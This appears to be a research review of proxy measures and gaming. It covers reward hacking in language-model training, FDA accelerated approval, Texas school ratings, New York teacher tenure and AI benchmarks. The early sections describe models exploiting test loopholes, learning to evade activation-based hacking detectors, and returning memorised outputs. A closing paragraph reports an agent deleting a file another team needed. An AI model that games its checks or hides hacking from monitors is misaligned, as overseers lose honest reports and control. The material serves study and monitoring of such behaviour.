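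Those runs differed only in the rewarded word. Deng and colleagues varied the models and the training plans, and found that a model with a higher starting rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times under different plans. Timing also varied with the training setup in Prime Intellect's other experiments. With the same prompts and the same hidden reward for the word "silver", the word took 38 to 77 steps to appear in half of the answers, depending on how the company scored the visible task. It spread fastest when the visible task was nearly impossible, and slowest when the model could steadily improve at the task.

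Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, since a rare hack then has more chances to appear and earn a reward. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose among problem orders they had designed to delay hacking. In real training runs, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the four they picked than with four standard orders. This shows that a forecast can lead to a better plan. To learn how much of the delay is due to the simulator, they would also have had to train on some of the designs it ranked badly.

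### Warning signs during training

Another approach is to question the model while it trains. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (PRIME), Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check which programs worked.

At regular checkpoints, they showed the model a fixed collection of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. Their probes asked about three things:

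- whether the program solves the task
- whether the incomplete tests would accept it
- how it could pass without solving the task

Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

The score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164. A warning 40 steps ahead leaves enough time to stop a run, but comes too late to help choose a better plan before the run starts. Beigi and colleagues picked the 0.35 threshold after seeing the results, but nearby thresholds gave the same order of events.

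They then grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by PRIME score and current hacking rate. The table gives the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| PRIME score | Hacking now: under 5% | 5–15% | 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores went on to hack 37% of the time, while those that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%. A developer who watched only the hacking rate would have expected the second group to hack more.

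In the table, the score is confounded with training time. Both the score and the hacking rate rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high score where hacking has not started is probably a later one, closer to the onset. Comparing checkpoints from the same step of different runs would show whether the score improves a forecast based on step count alone.

The forecast also depends on the reward staying the same. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed above 0.7. After they switched back to the incomplete tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A high score indicates how quickly hacking could spread if the reward allows it, so the score may stay high after a developer fixes the known loopholes.

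EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the probability of hacks that are still too rare to observe. Early in training, its estimates were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low, but their trend perfectly separated the 6 cases in which a type of hack later became common from the 10 in which it did not. However, most of the 10 came from models that had not been trained on hacks, which made the two groups easy to tell apart. The experiment also used supervised training on examples instead of reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI calls the result inconclusive.

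### When the warning signal becomes part of the reward

A developer with a good detector may want to use it for training as well as monitoring. Subtracting the detector's score from the reward should discourage hacking, but it also puts optimisation pressure on the detector, which is itself a proxy.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, found that two detectors withstood this pressure. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, which almost never hacked before training. They built the detectors before the model began to hack, using examples of hacking and honest work written by another model. The detectors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

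During training, flagged passages lost reward, and heavily flagged answers lost the bonus for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training, in all three runs with each detector. The models also solved more new problems without hacking than models trained without a detector. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured hacking with fixed rules that checked the final code for known exploits, so they could still find those exploits if a detector stopped working.

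Ustaomeroglu and Qu then ran 278 known hacks and 275 other answers through the trained models. Both detectors still flagged nearly all the hacks and raised few false alarms. This tests whether the detectors recognise old text, and the detectors might do worse on new answers written by the trained models. The researchers had also looked at some hacking answers before setting one of the alarm thresholds, so the detectors did not rely only on earlier data.

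Results were much less reliable when the penalty was added directly to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of to the reward. This lets training lower the detector's score by changing the activations it reads, without necessarily changing the answer. Of the four detectors tested this way, three failed to prevent hacking in the long run, and the fourth failed in one of three runs. By step 720, none of the four flagged the known hacks, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low.

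Fel and colleagues found a similar difference in the number puzzles, averaged over three runs. Subtracting the detector's score from the reward nearly eliminated attempts to open the forbidden file, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The detector's accuracy on old examples fell from 98% to between 87% and 90%. When training could also change the activations directly, hacking still stopped, but the detector's accuracy fell to 57% (guessing would give 50%). A new detector fitted to the changed model was 97% to 98% accurate.

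Models may, however, learn to hide the behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that most runs trained against simple detectors still ended in hacking, and that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training.

A developer who adds a detector-based penalty to the reward therefore needs a separate way to measure hacking. The earlier forecasts may also need redoing, because they were based on reference runs without that penalty.

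### Known loopholes, coding tasks and small models

All the onset forecasts come from settings where researchers knew the loopholes in advance. SimHack needs a label for every attempt in its reference runs, and the PRIME probes need a collection of known hacks. SimHack also covers only problems already in its pool, so it could forecast what happens when those problems come in a new order, but not when a developer adds a different kind of task with its own loophole.

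Outside coding, even dating the onset is harder. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models rewarded according to lists of criteria, with six biases planted in the scoring. It dates the onset to when the gap between the biased and unbiased rewards and the use of the shortcut in high-scoring answers have each risen past a threshold. The result depends on the thresholds, so the paper uses the most common result from 12 pairs. The onset varied substantially between biases.

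SimHack's test used reference runs on a very small model to forecast hacking in a small one, both from the Qwen3 family. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, hacking learned through supervised training spread to new coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen3 models. SimHack depends on how hacking spreads between problems, so reference runs on one family could give forecasts that are much too late for another.

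Developers also train far larger models for much longer than these studies did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters that made over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs contain about 19 million attempts in total, and the largest model in the PRIME study had 32 billion parameters.

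Both the forecasts and the results used to check them leave out any hacking that the researchers could not detect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found an example when they used their detector to steer a trained model's answers without further training. The known exploits disappeared from the code, but one program ignored its input and returned memorised outputs in the order of the tests. It passed, and a check for only the known exploits would have counted it as an honest solution.

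## Drug approval, schools and teacher tenure under real incentives

Researchers who train language models can change the reward and observe the effect. Such experiments are rarely possible with cancer drugs or schools, so most evidence on proxies with real stakes comes from institutions that used a proxy to make decisions and recorded later outcomes. Three American cases have good records: early approval of cancer drugs, school ratings in Texas and teacher tenure in New York City. In each case, someone could gain money or a job from a better score on the proxy.

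### How accelerated approval works

Proving that a cancer drug lengthens lives can take years. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases. According to Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, the FDA may base accelerated approval on any measure, such as a laboratory result or a scan, that it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

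For cancer drugs, the early measure is usually the response rate, which Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) define in *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* as the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%. Another common measure is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies.

The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients really benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If they don't, it can withdraw the approval, as it did on 30 September 2026 for one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival. Zepzelca remains on sale for another use because each approval covers only one.

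A company whose drug is already on the market has little reason to hurry its follow-up studies. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found that many of the studies the FDA had ordered after approving drugs and medical devices were behind schedule or overdue. Since December 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) is draft guidance on what counts as under way. According to RAPS, a society for drug regulation professionals, the FDA has also said that it will not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

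### How often the approvals held up

Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed all 167 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. A companion study by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at what the confirmatory trials had found. By August 2024 the results were:

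| Outcome | Approvals | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 102 | 61% |
| Converted, with longer survival in the confirmatory trial | 34 | 20% |
| Withdrawn | 31 | 19% |
| Unresolved | 34 | 20% |

The FDA confirmed about three approvals for every one it withdrew, but only a third of the confirmed drugs had lengthened survival in the confirmatory trial. Some of the others may have helped patients in another way. Of the 35 confirmatory trials that reported on quality of life, 14 found an improvement.

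Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite earlier research that found companies had, in more than half of cases, used proxies both to gain approval and to confirm the benefit. For example, Elbaz and colleagues note that the FDA can accept progression-free survival as confirmation for a drug it approved on response rate. A forecaster who counts every conversion to full approval as a success would often be checking one proxy against another.

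Elbaz and colleagues looked only at survival, in a wider group that included regular approvals. They found 147 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to early 2023 that had relied on a proxy and had later survival results from a randomised trial. Only 38 (26%) had shown longer survival. They counted a drug as successful if any one trial was positive and put withdrawn drugs in a separate category, and both choices raise the figure. But a trial can miss a real benefit if it is too small, or if patients in the comparison group take the new drug later.

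The unresolved approvals will probably do worse than the resolved ones, because good results tend to come sooner. Drugs that lengthened survival took a median of 2.2 years to gain regular approval, while those that gained it without showing longer survival took 3.7 years. A forecaster who looked only at resolved cases would expect 77% of the remaining approvals to succeed, which is likely too high.

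The size of the early effect also helps predict whether a drug will be withdrawn. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues rated the original trials on a European scale of clinical benefit. The odds of withdrawal were about 4.6 times as high for drugs with low ratings as for the others, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 14 times. Early results therefore have some predictive value even when a company has much to gain from them.

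### Poor proxies and favourable choices

Response rate may be a poor guide to survival even if companies choose and report results impartially. A drug can shrink tumours for a few months without changing how long patients live. It can also harm them in some other way, as the heart drugs in the arrhythmia trial did while suppressing abnormal heartbeats. Naci and colleagues describe the usual cancer proxies as weakly to moderately associated with survival or quality of life.

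Companies can add to the problem by choosing what to submit. Suppose a company tries a drug on ten kinds of cancer, with 130 patients each, which is about the usual size of the trials behind these approvals. The true response rate is 30% in every cancer. Each result has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the highest of the ten will be about 36% on average. If the company seeks approval for that cancer alone, the drug will look better to the FDA than it is, even if the company falsifies nothing. This effect is called the optimiser's curse.

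A new trial that measures both response rate and survival could distinguish a lucky early result from a poor proxy. If the response rate falls back from 36% to 30%, the company had picked a lucky result. If it stays at 36% but patients live no longer, the proxy was poor. The two problems also need different remedies. Confirming a drug by progression-free survival in a new randomised trial guards against lucky early results but does little about the weak link between tumour growth and survival.

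The published counts of withdrawn drug approvals do not show whether the proxy was a weak forecast to begin with or companies gamed it. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit and 10 for concerns about safety, efficacy or both, and either problem could explain these 22. The other 9 were for missing confirmatory data, which is not evidence for or against the proxy. Most of the original trials lacked a comparison group, and 84% used response rate as their main measure. Companies had plenty of room to choose favourable results, but nobody knows how much of the record this explains.

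### What early access gained and cost

Waiting for survival data also harms patients, because some die before an effective drug reaches them. Naci and colleagues estimated how accelerated approval affected people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older adults. For 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020, they compared early access with waiting until each confirmatory trial had finished.

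About 179,000 patients received the drugs during the early-access period and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. However, 55% of patients took a drug for a use with no demonstrated survival benefit. Early access added $20.1 billion to Medicare's spending, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. That cost ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

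Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain: nivolumab for melanoma, and pembrolizumab and pemetrexed for a common type of lung cancer. This is the best argument for tolerating a high failure rate. If a stricter rule had prevented twenty useless approvals but delayed one of these three by several years, patients could have been worse off overall. The FDA might partly avoid this trade-off by being stricter mainly with drugs whose early results are weak, since it has to withdraw these more often.

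Naci and colleagues extrapolated their estimate from the trials' median survival times because they could not follow individual patients' survival. They also assumed in effect that each confirmatory trial would have taken just as long without early approval. If companies had no sales until the trial ended, they might have finished it sooner, and early access would then have gained fewer years of life than the estimate suggests.

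### School ratings in Texas

In the 1990s Texas rated its high schools mainly by the share of 10th-grade pupils who passed exams in maths, reading and writing. A school's rating depended on its worst result for any group, including white, Black, Hispanic and poor pupils, if the group made up at least 10% of the school. The worst result was in maths more than 90% of the time.

Newspapers printed the ratings, and many principals believed their jobs depended on them. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% in 1995. The requirement rose by 5 percentage points a year, to 50% in 2000. To earn the higher rating of "Recognized", a school needed 70% at first and 80% from 1998.

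In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) used the rising requirement to measure how pressure on schools affected pupils. They predicted each school's pass rates from pupils' backgrounds and 8th-grade scores. A school with a predicted pass rate of 35% was safe from a low rating in 1995, had an even chance of one in 1997 and was almost certain to get one in 1998 unless it improved. This let them compare pupils who attended the same school in safer and riskier years.

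Their data covered 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999, and included college records and earnings at about age 25. The table shows how pressure changed pupils' results. The first three columns are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks effects statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Passed maths on time | Attended a four-year college | Earned a bachelor's degree | Annual earnings at 25 |
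|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At risk of a low rating** | | | | |
| All pupils | +0.8* | +0.6* | +0.4* | +$141 |
| Pupils who had failed an 8th-grade exam | +4.7* | +1.9* | +1.3* | +$298* |
| **Close to a higher rating** | | | | |
| All pupils | +0.6 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −$232 |
| Pupils who had failed an 8th-grade exam | −0.4 | −1.8* | −0.7* | −$748* |

In schools at risk of a low rating, the proxy and the final outcomes rose together. The gains went to pupils who had failed an exam in 8th grade. Their maths scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, and they later earned about 2% more. Deming and colleagues estimate that earnings rose by around 1% overall, or $141, but this figure is less certain because the gain could be due to chance.

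In schools close to a higher rating, pupils who had not passed their 8th-grade exams later earned about 5% less. Pupils who had passed did not gain enough to offset this loss.

### How schools removed pupils from the count

The difference probably arose because the easiest way to improve a rating depended on the kind of school. Pupils in special education could take the exam, but their scores did not count towards the rating. A school could therefore raise its pass rate by moving weak pupils into special education.

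Moving failing pupils into special education works best in small groups. Suppose 15 of a group's 20 pupils would pass, and the school needs 80%. Moving two failing pupils raises the pass rate from 75% to 83% (15 of 18). Suppose instead that 70 of 200 pupils would pass, and the school needs 40%. It would have to move 25 pupils, or teach well enough for 10 more to pass. The schools at risk of a low rating were mostly large, with many struggling pupils, while those close to a higher rating were smaller and had few struggling pupils.

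Low-scoring pupils in schools close to a higher rating became 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter special education between 8th and 10th grade, which more than doubled the usual rate of about 2%. In schools at risk of a low rating, the rate fell slightly.

The new label also changed what pupils learned. Pupils in special education did not have to pass the exam to graduate, and low-scoring pupils in these schools later passed fewer maths courses, while those in schools at risk of a low rating passed more. When Deming and colleagues adjusted for special education status, the losses in college attendance and earnings disappeared. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the pupils whom schools moved into special education may have differed from the others in ways the data do not record.

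High-school graduation would have been a misleading proxy here. Low-scoring pupils in schools close to a higher rating became slightly more likely to graduate but later earned less. The increase in graduation, which may be due to chance, came from special-education diplomas.

Deming and colleagues also checked whether something other than the ratings could explain the results. Some schools would have been at risk because of one group of pupils, but that group was slightly too small to count toward the rating. Pupils in these schools showed almost no effect, which suggests that the ratings were responsible. Pupils who left Texas are missing from the college and earnings records, but pressure on schools did not noticeably change how many were missing.

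### Teacher tenure in New York City

New York's teachers become eligible for tenure, which strongly protects them from dismissal, after three years on probation, and until 2009 nearly all of them received it. In November of that year Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced that pupils' test results would count in the decision. The share of teachers who received tenure as soon as they were eligible fell from 97% in 2010 to 64% in 2012, although most of the others had their probation extended.

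Dinerstein and Opper (2023), in *Screening with Multitasking*, studied how teachers responded. They measured each teacher's value-added, meaning how much better the teacher's pupils did than similar pupils with other teachers. The tenure decision used value-added on that year's tests. Dinerstein and Opper also measured teachers' effects on attendance, grades and later test scores, which the decision did not use. They combined these into one index of untested work, weighting each measure by how well it predicted high school graduation.

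Dinerstein and Opper studied teachers who were partway through probation when the mayor made the announcement. They compared these teachers' results before and after it, allowing for the normal effect of experience, and used tenured colleagues to account for other changes in the city's schools. Value-added on the tests rose by 0.019 to 0.033 standard deviations of pupils' scores, while the index of untested work fell by 0.064 in equivalent units. Pupils' test scores and grades both fell the following year, which suggests that teachers had moved towards lessons with short-lived benefits.

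This is ordinary teaching to the test, and pupils lost more from it than they gained. But it also improved the ranking of teachers by test results, because those who had been better at untested work before the announcement raised their results more than the others did.

### Why gaming improved the choice of teachers

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 hours a week to prepare lessons. Ana can raise test results by 2 points for each hour she spends preparing for the tests. She is very good at other work, such as keeping pupils interested in school, so she spends only 5 hours on the tests and raises results by 10 points. Ben can raise results by 1.2 points an hour and is poor at everything else, so he spends 9 hours on the tests and raises results by 10.8 points. A school that looked only at test results would keep Ben rather than Ana.

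The school now announces that tenure will depend on test results, and both teachers spend all 10 hours on raising them. Ana gains 20 points and Ben 12, so the school keeps Ana. Her pupils miss out on her other work while she is on probation, but she returns to it once she has tenure.

In Dinerstein and Opper's model, a teacher's output on each task is effort times ability, and the cost of effort is c(e₁, e₂), where e₁ is effort on the tests and e₂ is effort on everything else. The result depends on the sign of

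∂²c / ∂e₁∂e₂

This is positive if working harder on the tests makes it harder to put effort into other things, as it does for Ana. In that case, announcing the rule reduces untested work during probation but improves the choice of which teachers to keep. The proof covers cases where teachers care enough about keeping their jobs or where the cost function is quadratic.

If the sign is negative, both effects reverse. Suppose calmer classrooms help pupils with the tests and with everything else. A teacher who is good at other work then already has better test results before the school announces that tenure will depend on them. After the announcement, pupils would gain from the extra effort during probation. But the school would keep worse teachers afterwards, because scores would reflect this other ability less and the ability to raise scores more.

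According to an earlier abstract of *Screening with Multitasking*, gaming improves selection if three conditions are met: teachers place a similar value on keeping their jobs, a form of single crossing holds, and teachers and the school want similar things from the work. In the example, the school could choose wrongly if Ana had an offer from a private school and did not bother to prepare for the test, or if Ben raised his results by giving pupils the answers, which takes no teaching ability. Frankel and Kartik's model, in which gaming makes forecasts worse, covers cases like Ben's, where gaming ability is unrelated to quality.

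To estimate how much selection improved, Dinerstein and Opper simulated a rule that gives tenure to the 67% of teachers with the best test results. Teachers' response to the incentive changed only 4.3% of tenure decisions. But the teachers who gained tenure because of that response were 2.4 standard deviations (measured across teachers) better at untested work than those who lost it, and only slightly worse at tested work.

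An ideal tenure rule that took account of all the measured work would have raised the average quality of tenured teachers by 0.198, compared with an unannounced rule based on test results. Teachers' response to the announced rule raised average quality by 0.055, which closed 28% of the gap.

Pupils lose about 0.064 a year in untested work during a three-year probation, and gain about 0.056 a year afterwards from the better choice of teachers. The total gain exceeds the total loss if teachers stay at least three and a half years after tenure. This assumes that teachers return to their old way of teaching, but the data on untested work are too imprecise to confirm this. If they never did, the response would close only 9.4% of the gap.

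### What each comparison can establish

| Case | What researchers compared | What this can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | Early and later results for the same drugs | How often the FDA's forecasts held up | Whether the reward for a high response rate made it a worse proxy |
| Texas schools | Pupils in the same school in safer and riskier years | How extra pressure changed pupils' later lives | Whether pupils would have done better with no ratings |
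| New York teachers | The same teachers before and after the announcement, relative to tenured colleagues | How teachers changed their work | How much the city's actual tenure decisions improved |

The drug record has no comparison group, because every company that measured response rates stood to gain from high ones. Academic trials might provide one. If response rates predicted survival better in academic trials than in company trials with similar drugs and patients, that would be evidence of gaming. The record is also selective, since nobody can count the good drugs that companies dropped because few tumours shrank.

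Texas rated every school, so the comparison leaves out any effect the ratings had on all schools alike. If every school cut back on art to make time for maths, for example, the estimates would not include the harm. The results also combine the effects of honest teaching and gaming. They show that the combination helped pupils in one kind of school and hurt them in another, but not what effect teaching or gaming would have had alone.

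The New York result is the least direct of the three. Dinerstein and Opper observed how teachers changed their work, but the 28% comes from a simulated rule and forecasts of how teachers would perform after tenure. In practice, principals made recommendations and could argue against the test results. The measure of quality also depends on how well attendance and grades predict graduation, and graduation is itself an early proxy for pupils' adult lives.

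A forecaster can look for signs of gaming long before the final outcome is known. In Texas, counting the pupils newly placed in special education would have revealed such a sign years before anyone could measure their earnings. In New York, the sign appeared after a year, when pupils' scores fell under their next teacher. For a cancer drug, an independent trial could measure the response rate again within months, although a stable response rate would not show that patients live longer.

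## Small training runs and benchmarks as forecasts of AI performance

AI developers train small models to forecast which training data will suit a large one. Customers use the finished model's benchmark scores to forecast how useful it will be. A developer has little reason to game its own small runs, because doing so would give it a worse large model, but it can gain a lot from a high benchmark score.

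### Choosing training data with small models

Developers decide which texts a language model will learn from, how strictly to filter out poor writing and how many duplicates to remove. Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost far too much. Many developers therefore train a small model on each one and train the large model on the dataset that produced the best small model.

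Developers who use small training runs to choose a dataset rarely find out whether they chose well, because they never train a large model on the datasets they rejected. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training models on all 25 of its datasets. It used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which vary a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The final outcome was the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

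Ranking the 25 datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models picked the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It got about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong, though some of these mistakes matter little because the two datasets are almost equally good. The small runs are still accurate for the computing power they use, which is only about 2% of that of a full run.

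Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from models of several sizes and extending it to 1 billion parameters. None led to better decisions than ranking models of a single size using the same amount of computing. Only a curve could predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but the curves they tried did not predict this well enough to justify the extra runs.

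Magnusson and colleagues often made better predictions by scoring small models on a different measure from the one they wanted to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 20% after training on one dataset and 24% after training on another, but prefers the same wrong answer both times. Its accuracy on that question is zero in both cases, but the higher probability suggests that the second dataset is better. Using such probabilities, they could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, with 0.01% of the computing power of a full run. Probabilities helped on two programming benchmarks where small models' accuracy had been almost useless, but neither score helped on two maths benchmarks.

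Adding up the probabilities of all the answers, right and wrong, often worked about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may show whether the model has read about the topic at all. A data team whose bonus depended on the total could therefore raise it by adding text that resembles the test questions, even if the model got no better at answering them. *DataDecide* does not test how well the total predicts performance when people have an incentive to raise it.

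### When training settings change the ranking

Small runs can mislead even without gaming if the developer trains the large model with different settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a well-known dataset with a version that had fewer duplicates. The original was better at one learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, but worse at a slightly higher rate.

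They explain this by approximating how one training step changes the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error on separate validation text:

change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the step's direction suits the validation text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces that gain. Suppose a is 10 and b is 20 for dataset A, while a is 8 and b is 5 for dataset B. At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.80 and B by 0.75. At 0.2, A lowers it by 1.20 and B by 1.40, so the ranking reverses.

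Developers usually tune a large model's learning rate to the dataset they have chosen. Small runs that all use one fixed learning rate may therefore favour a dataset that happens to suit that rate. The small runs are then not comparable to the large one, because the choice of dataset affects performance differently in each.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, typically 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The ranking then depends almost entirely on *a*, which changes less with model size. They tested this on 23 datasets and tuned the large models separately for each. At the usual learning rates, the small models' ranking had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking. At rates below 0.0001, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

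The remedy makes the small model worse, since the model learns very little. The model still works as a proxy because it roughly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text. A developer who picks validation text unlike what customers need will therefore get a reliable ranking for the wrong purpose.

Wang and colleagues argue that *DataDecide*'s results may also depend on its fixed training settings. Both studies stop at about 1 billion parameters, roughly a five-hundredth the size of Reflection's Beam model. Wang and colleagues' proof that low learning rates preserve the ranking applies only to a much simpler type of model, so the evidence for the largest language models is indirect.

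### Predicting one benchmark from another

Developers often report 40 or more benchmark scores when they release a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, present BenchPress, a method that predicts missing scores from known ones. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

BenchPress describes each model by two numbers and each benchmark by two weights. In simplified form, the prediction is

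log odds of the score ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 percentage points. They also tested 27 newer models, using only data from before each model's release plus five of its own scores, and the median error was 4.8 points. That is quite accurate, considering that different testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

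The test can only use published scores. If a developer leaves out a benchmark because its model did badly, BenchPress will probably predict too high a score on that benchmark, and there will be no published score to correct the prediction.

Accurate predictions of this kind do not show that any of the benchmarks predicts usefulness. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its usefulness at work, its skill at exam-like questions and some luck. These are independent, with a variance across models of 1 for usefulness and 0.5 for luck. The more that models differ in exam skill, the better the benchmarks predict one another and the worse they predict usefulness:

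| Variance of exam skill | Correlation between two benchmarks | Correlation between a benchmark and usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

If some developers started to train heavily for exam-like questions and others did not, exam skill would vary more across models. Benchmarks would then agree more closely while becoming less informative, and a method like BenchPress would look better.

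Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not claim that the other benchmarks are unnecessary. Running them can still show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test questions before. Benchmarks also influence what developers try to improve, so if everyone switched to the same five, developers would have more reason to train for those.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can raise a public score without changing how they train, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions there privately and choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

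As with the best of 100 teaching programmes, the highest-scoring version's score is partly luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

Companies with many models on the site also received more data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 30%. Training on this data more than doubled one model's win rate on a test with similar questions.

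LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the findings. It said that any developer may submit models for testing, and that it is not unfair to one company if another chooses to submit more. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for versions that the public cannot use.

This reply mainly addresses fairness between companies, not whether the scores are good forecasts. If every company tested 27 versions, the competition would be fair, but every winning score would still be too high at first. New votes on the released version would gradually correct for luck, but not for a version that had learned to please voters without becoming more useful, because the new voters would probably have the same tastes.

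### Patches that pass the tests

Researchers can check a benchmark by asking the people who would have to use a model's work. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI. A model reads a bug report and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. An automated grader then runs tests on the patch.

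METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects, the people who decide which changes go in, to review 296 AI-written patches. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they mostly applied their usual standards. About half of the patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to accept, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers.

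To make this adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. After the adjustment, models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. With that gap, a model that passes the tests on 60% of the bugs would have an acceptance rate of about 24% before the adjustment and 36% after it.

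Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, and the tests had missed this. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. The gap does not show that developers had gamed the benchmark, because a model could produce patches like these either by learning only to pass tests or because it had not been given the project's conventions.

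The gap varies between models, so a customer can't correct for it by subtracting 24 points from every score, the way investors in Stein's model subtract the usual inflation from a company's earnings. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models, so its benchmark score overstated the share of its patches that maintainers would accept by more than theirs did.

Tests can also reject valid fixes. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 bugs and found this problem in only one case.

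METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that had been the best on the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study probably understates what a model can do with help. Human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, but the models had only one attempt. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may differ for current models.

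Acceptance by a maintainer is still only a proxy for usefulness. In early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI. This may be partly because they spent time checking and repairing patches that passed the tests.

### How often models cheat

A high score is harder to interpret if the model may have cheated to get it. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios, in which Gray Swan runs every variant five times. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

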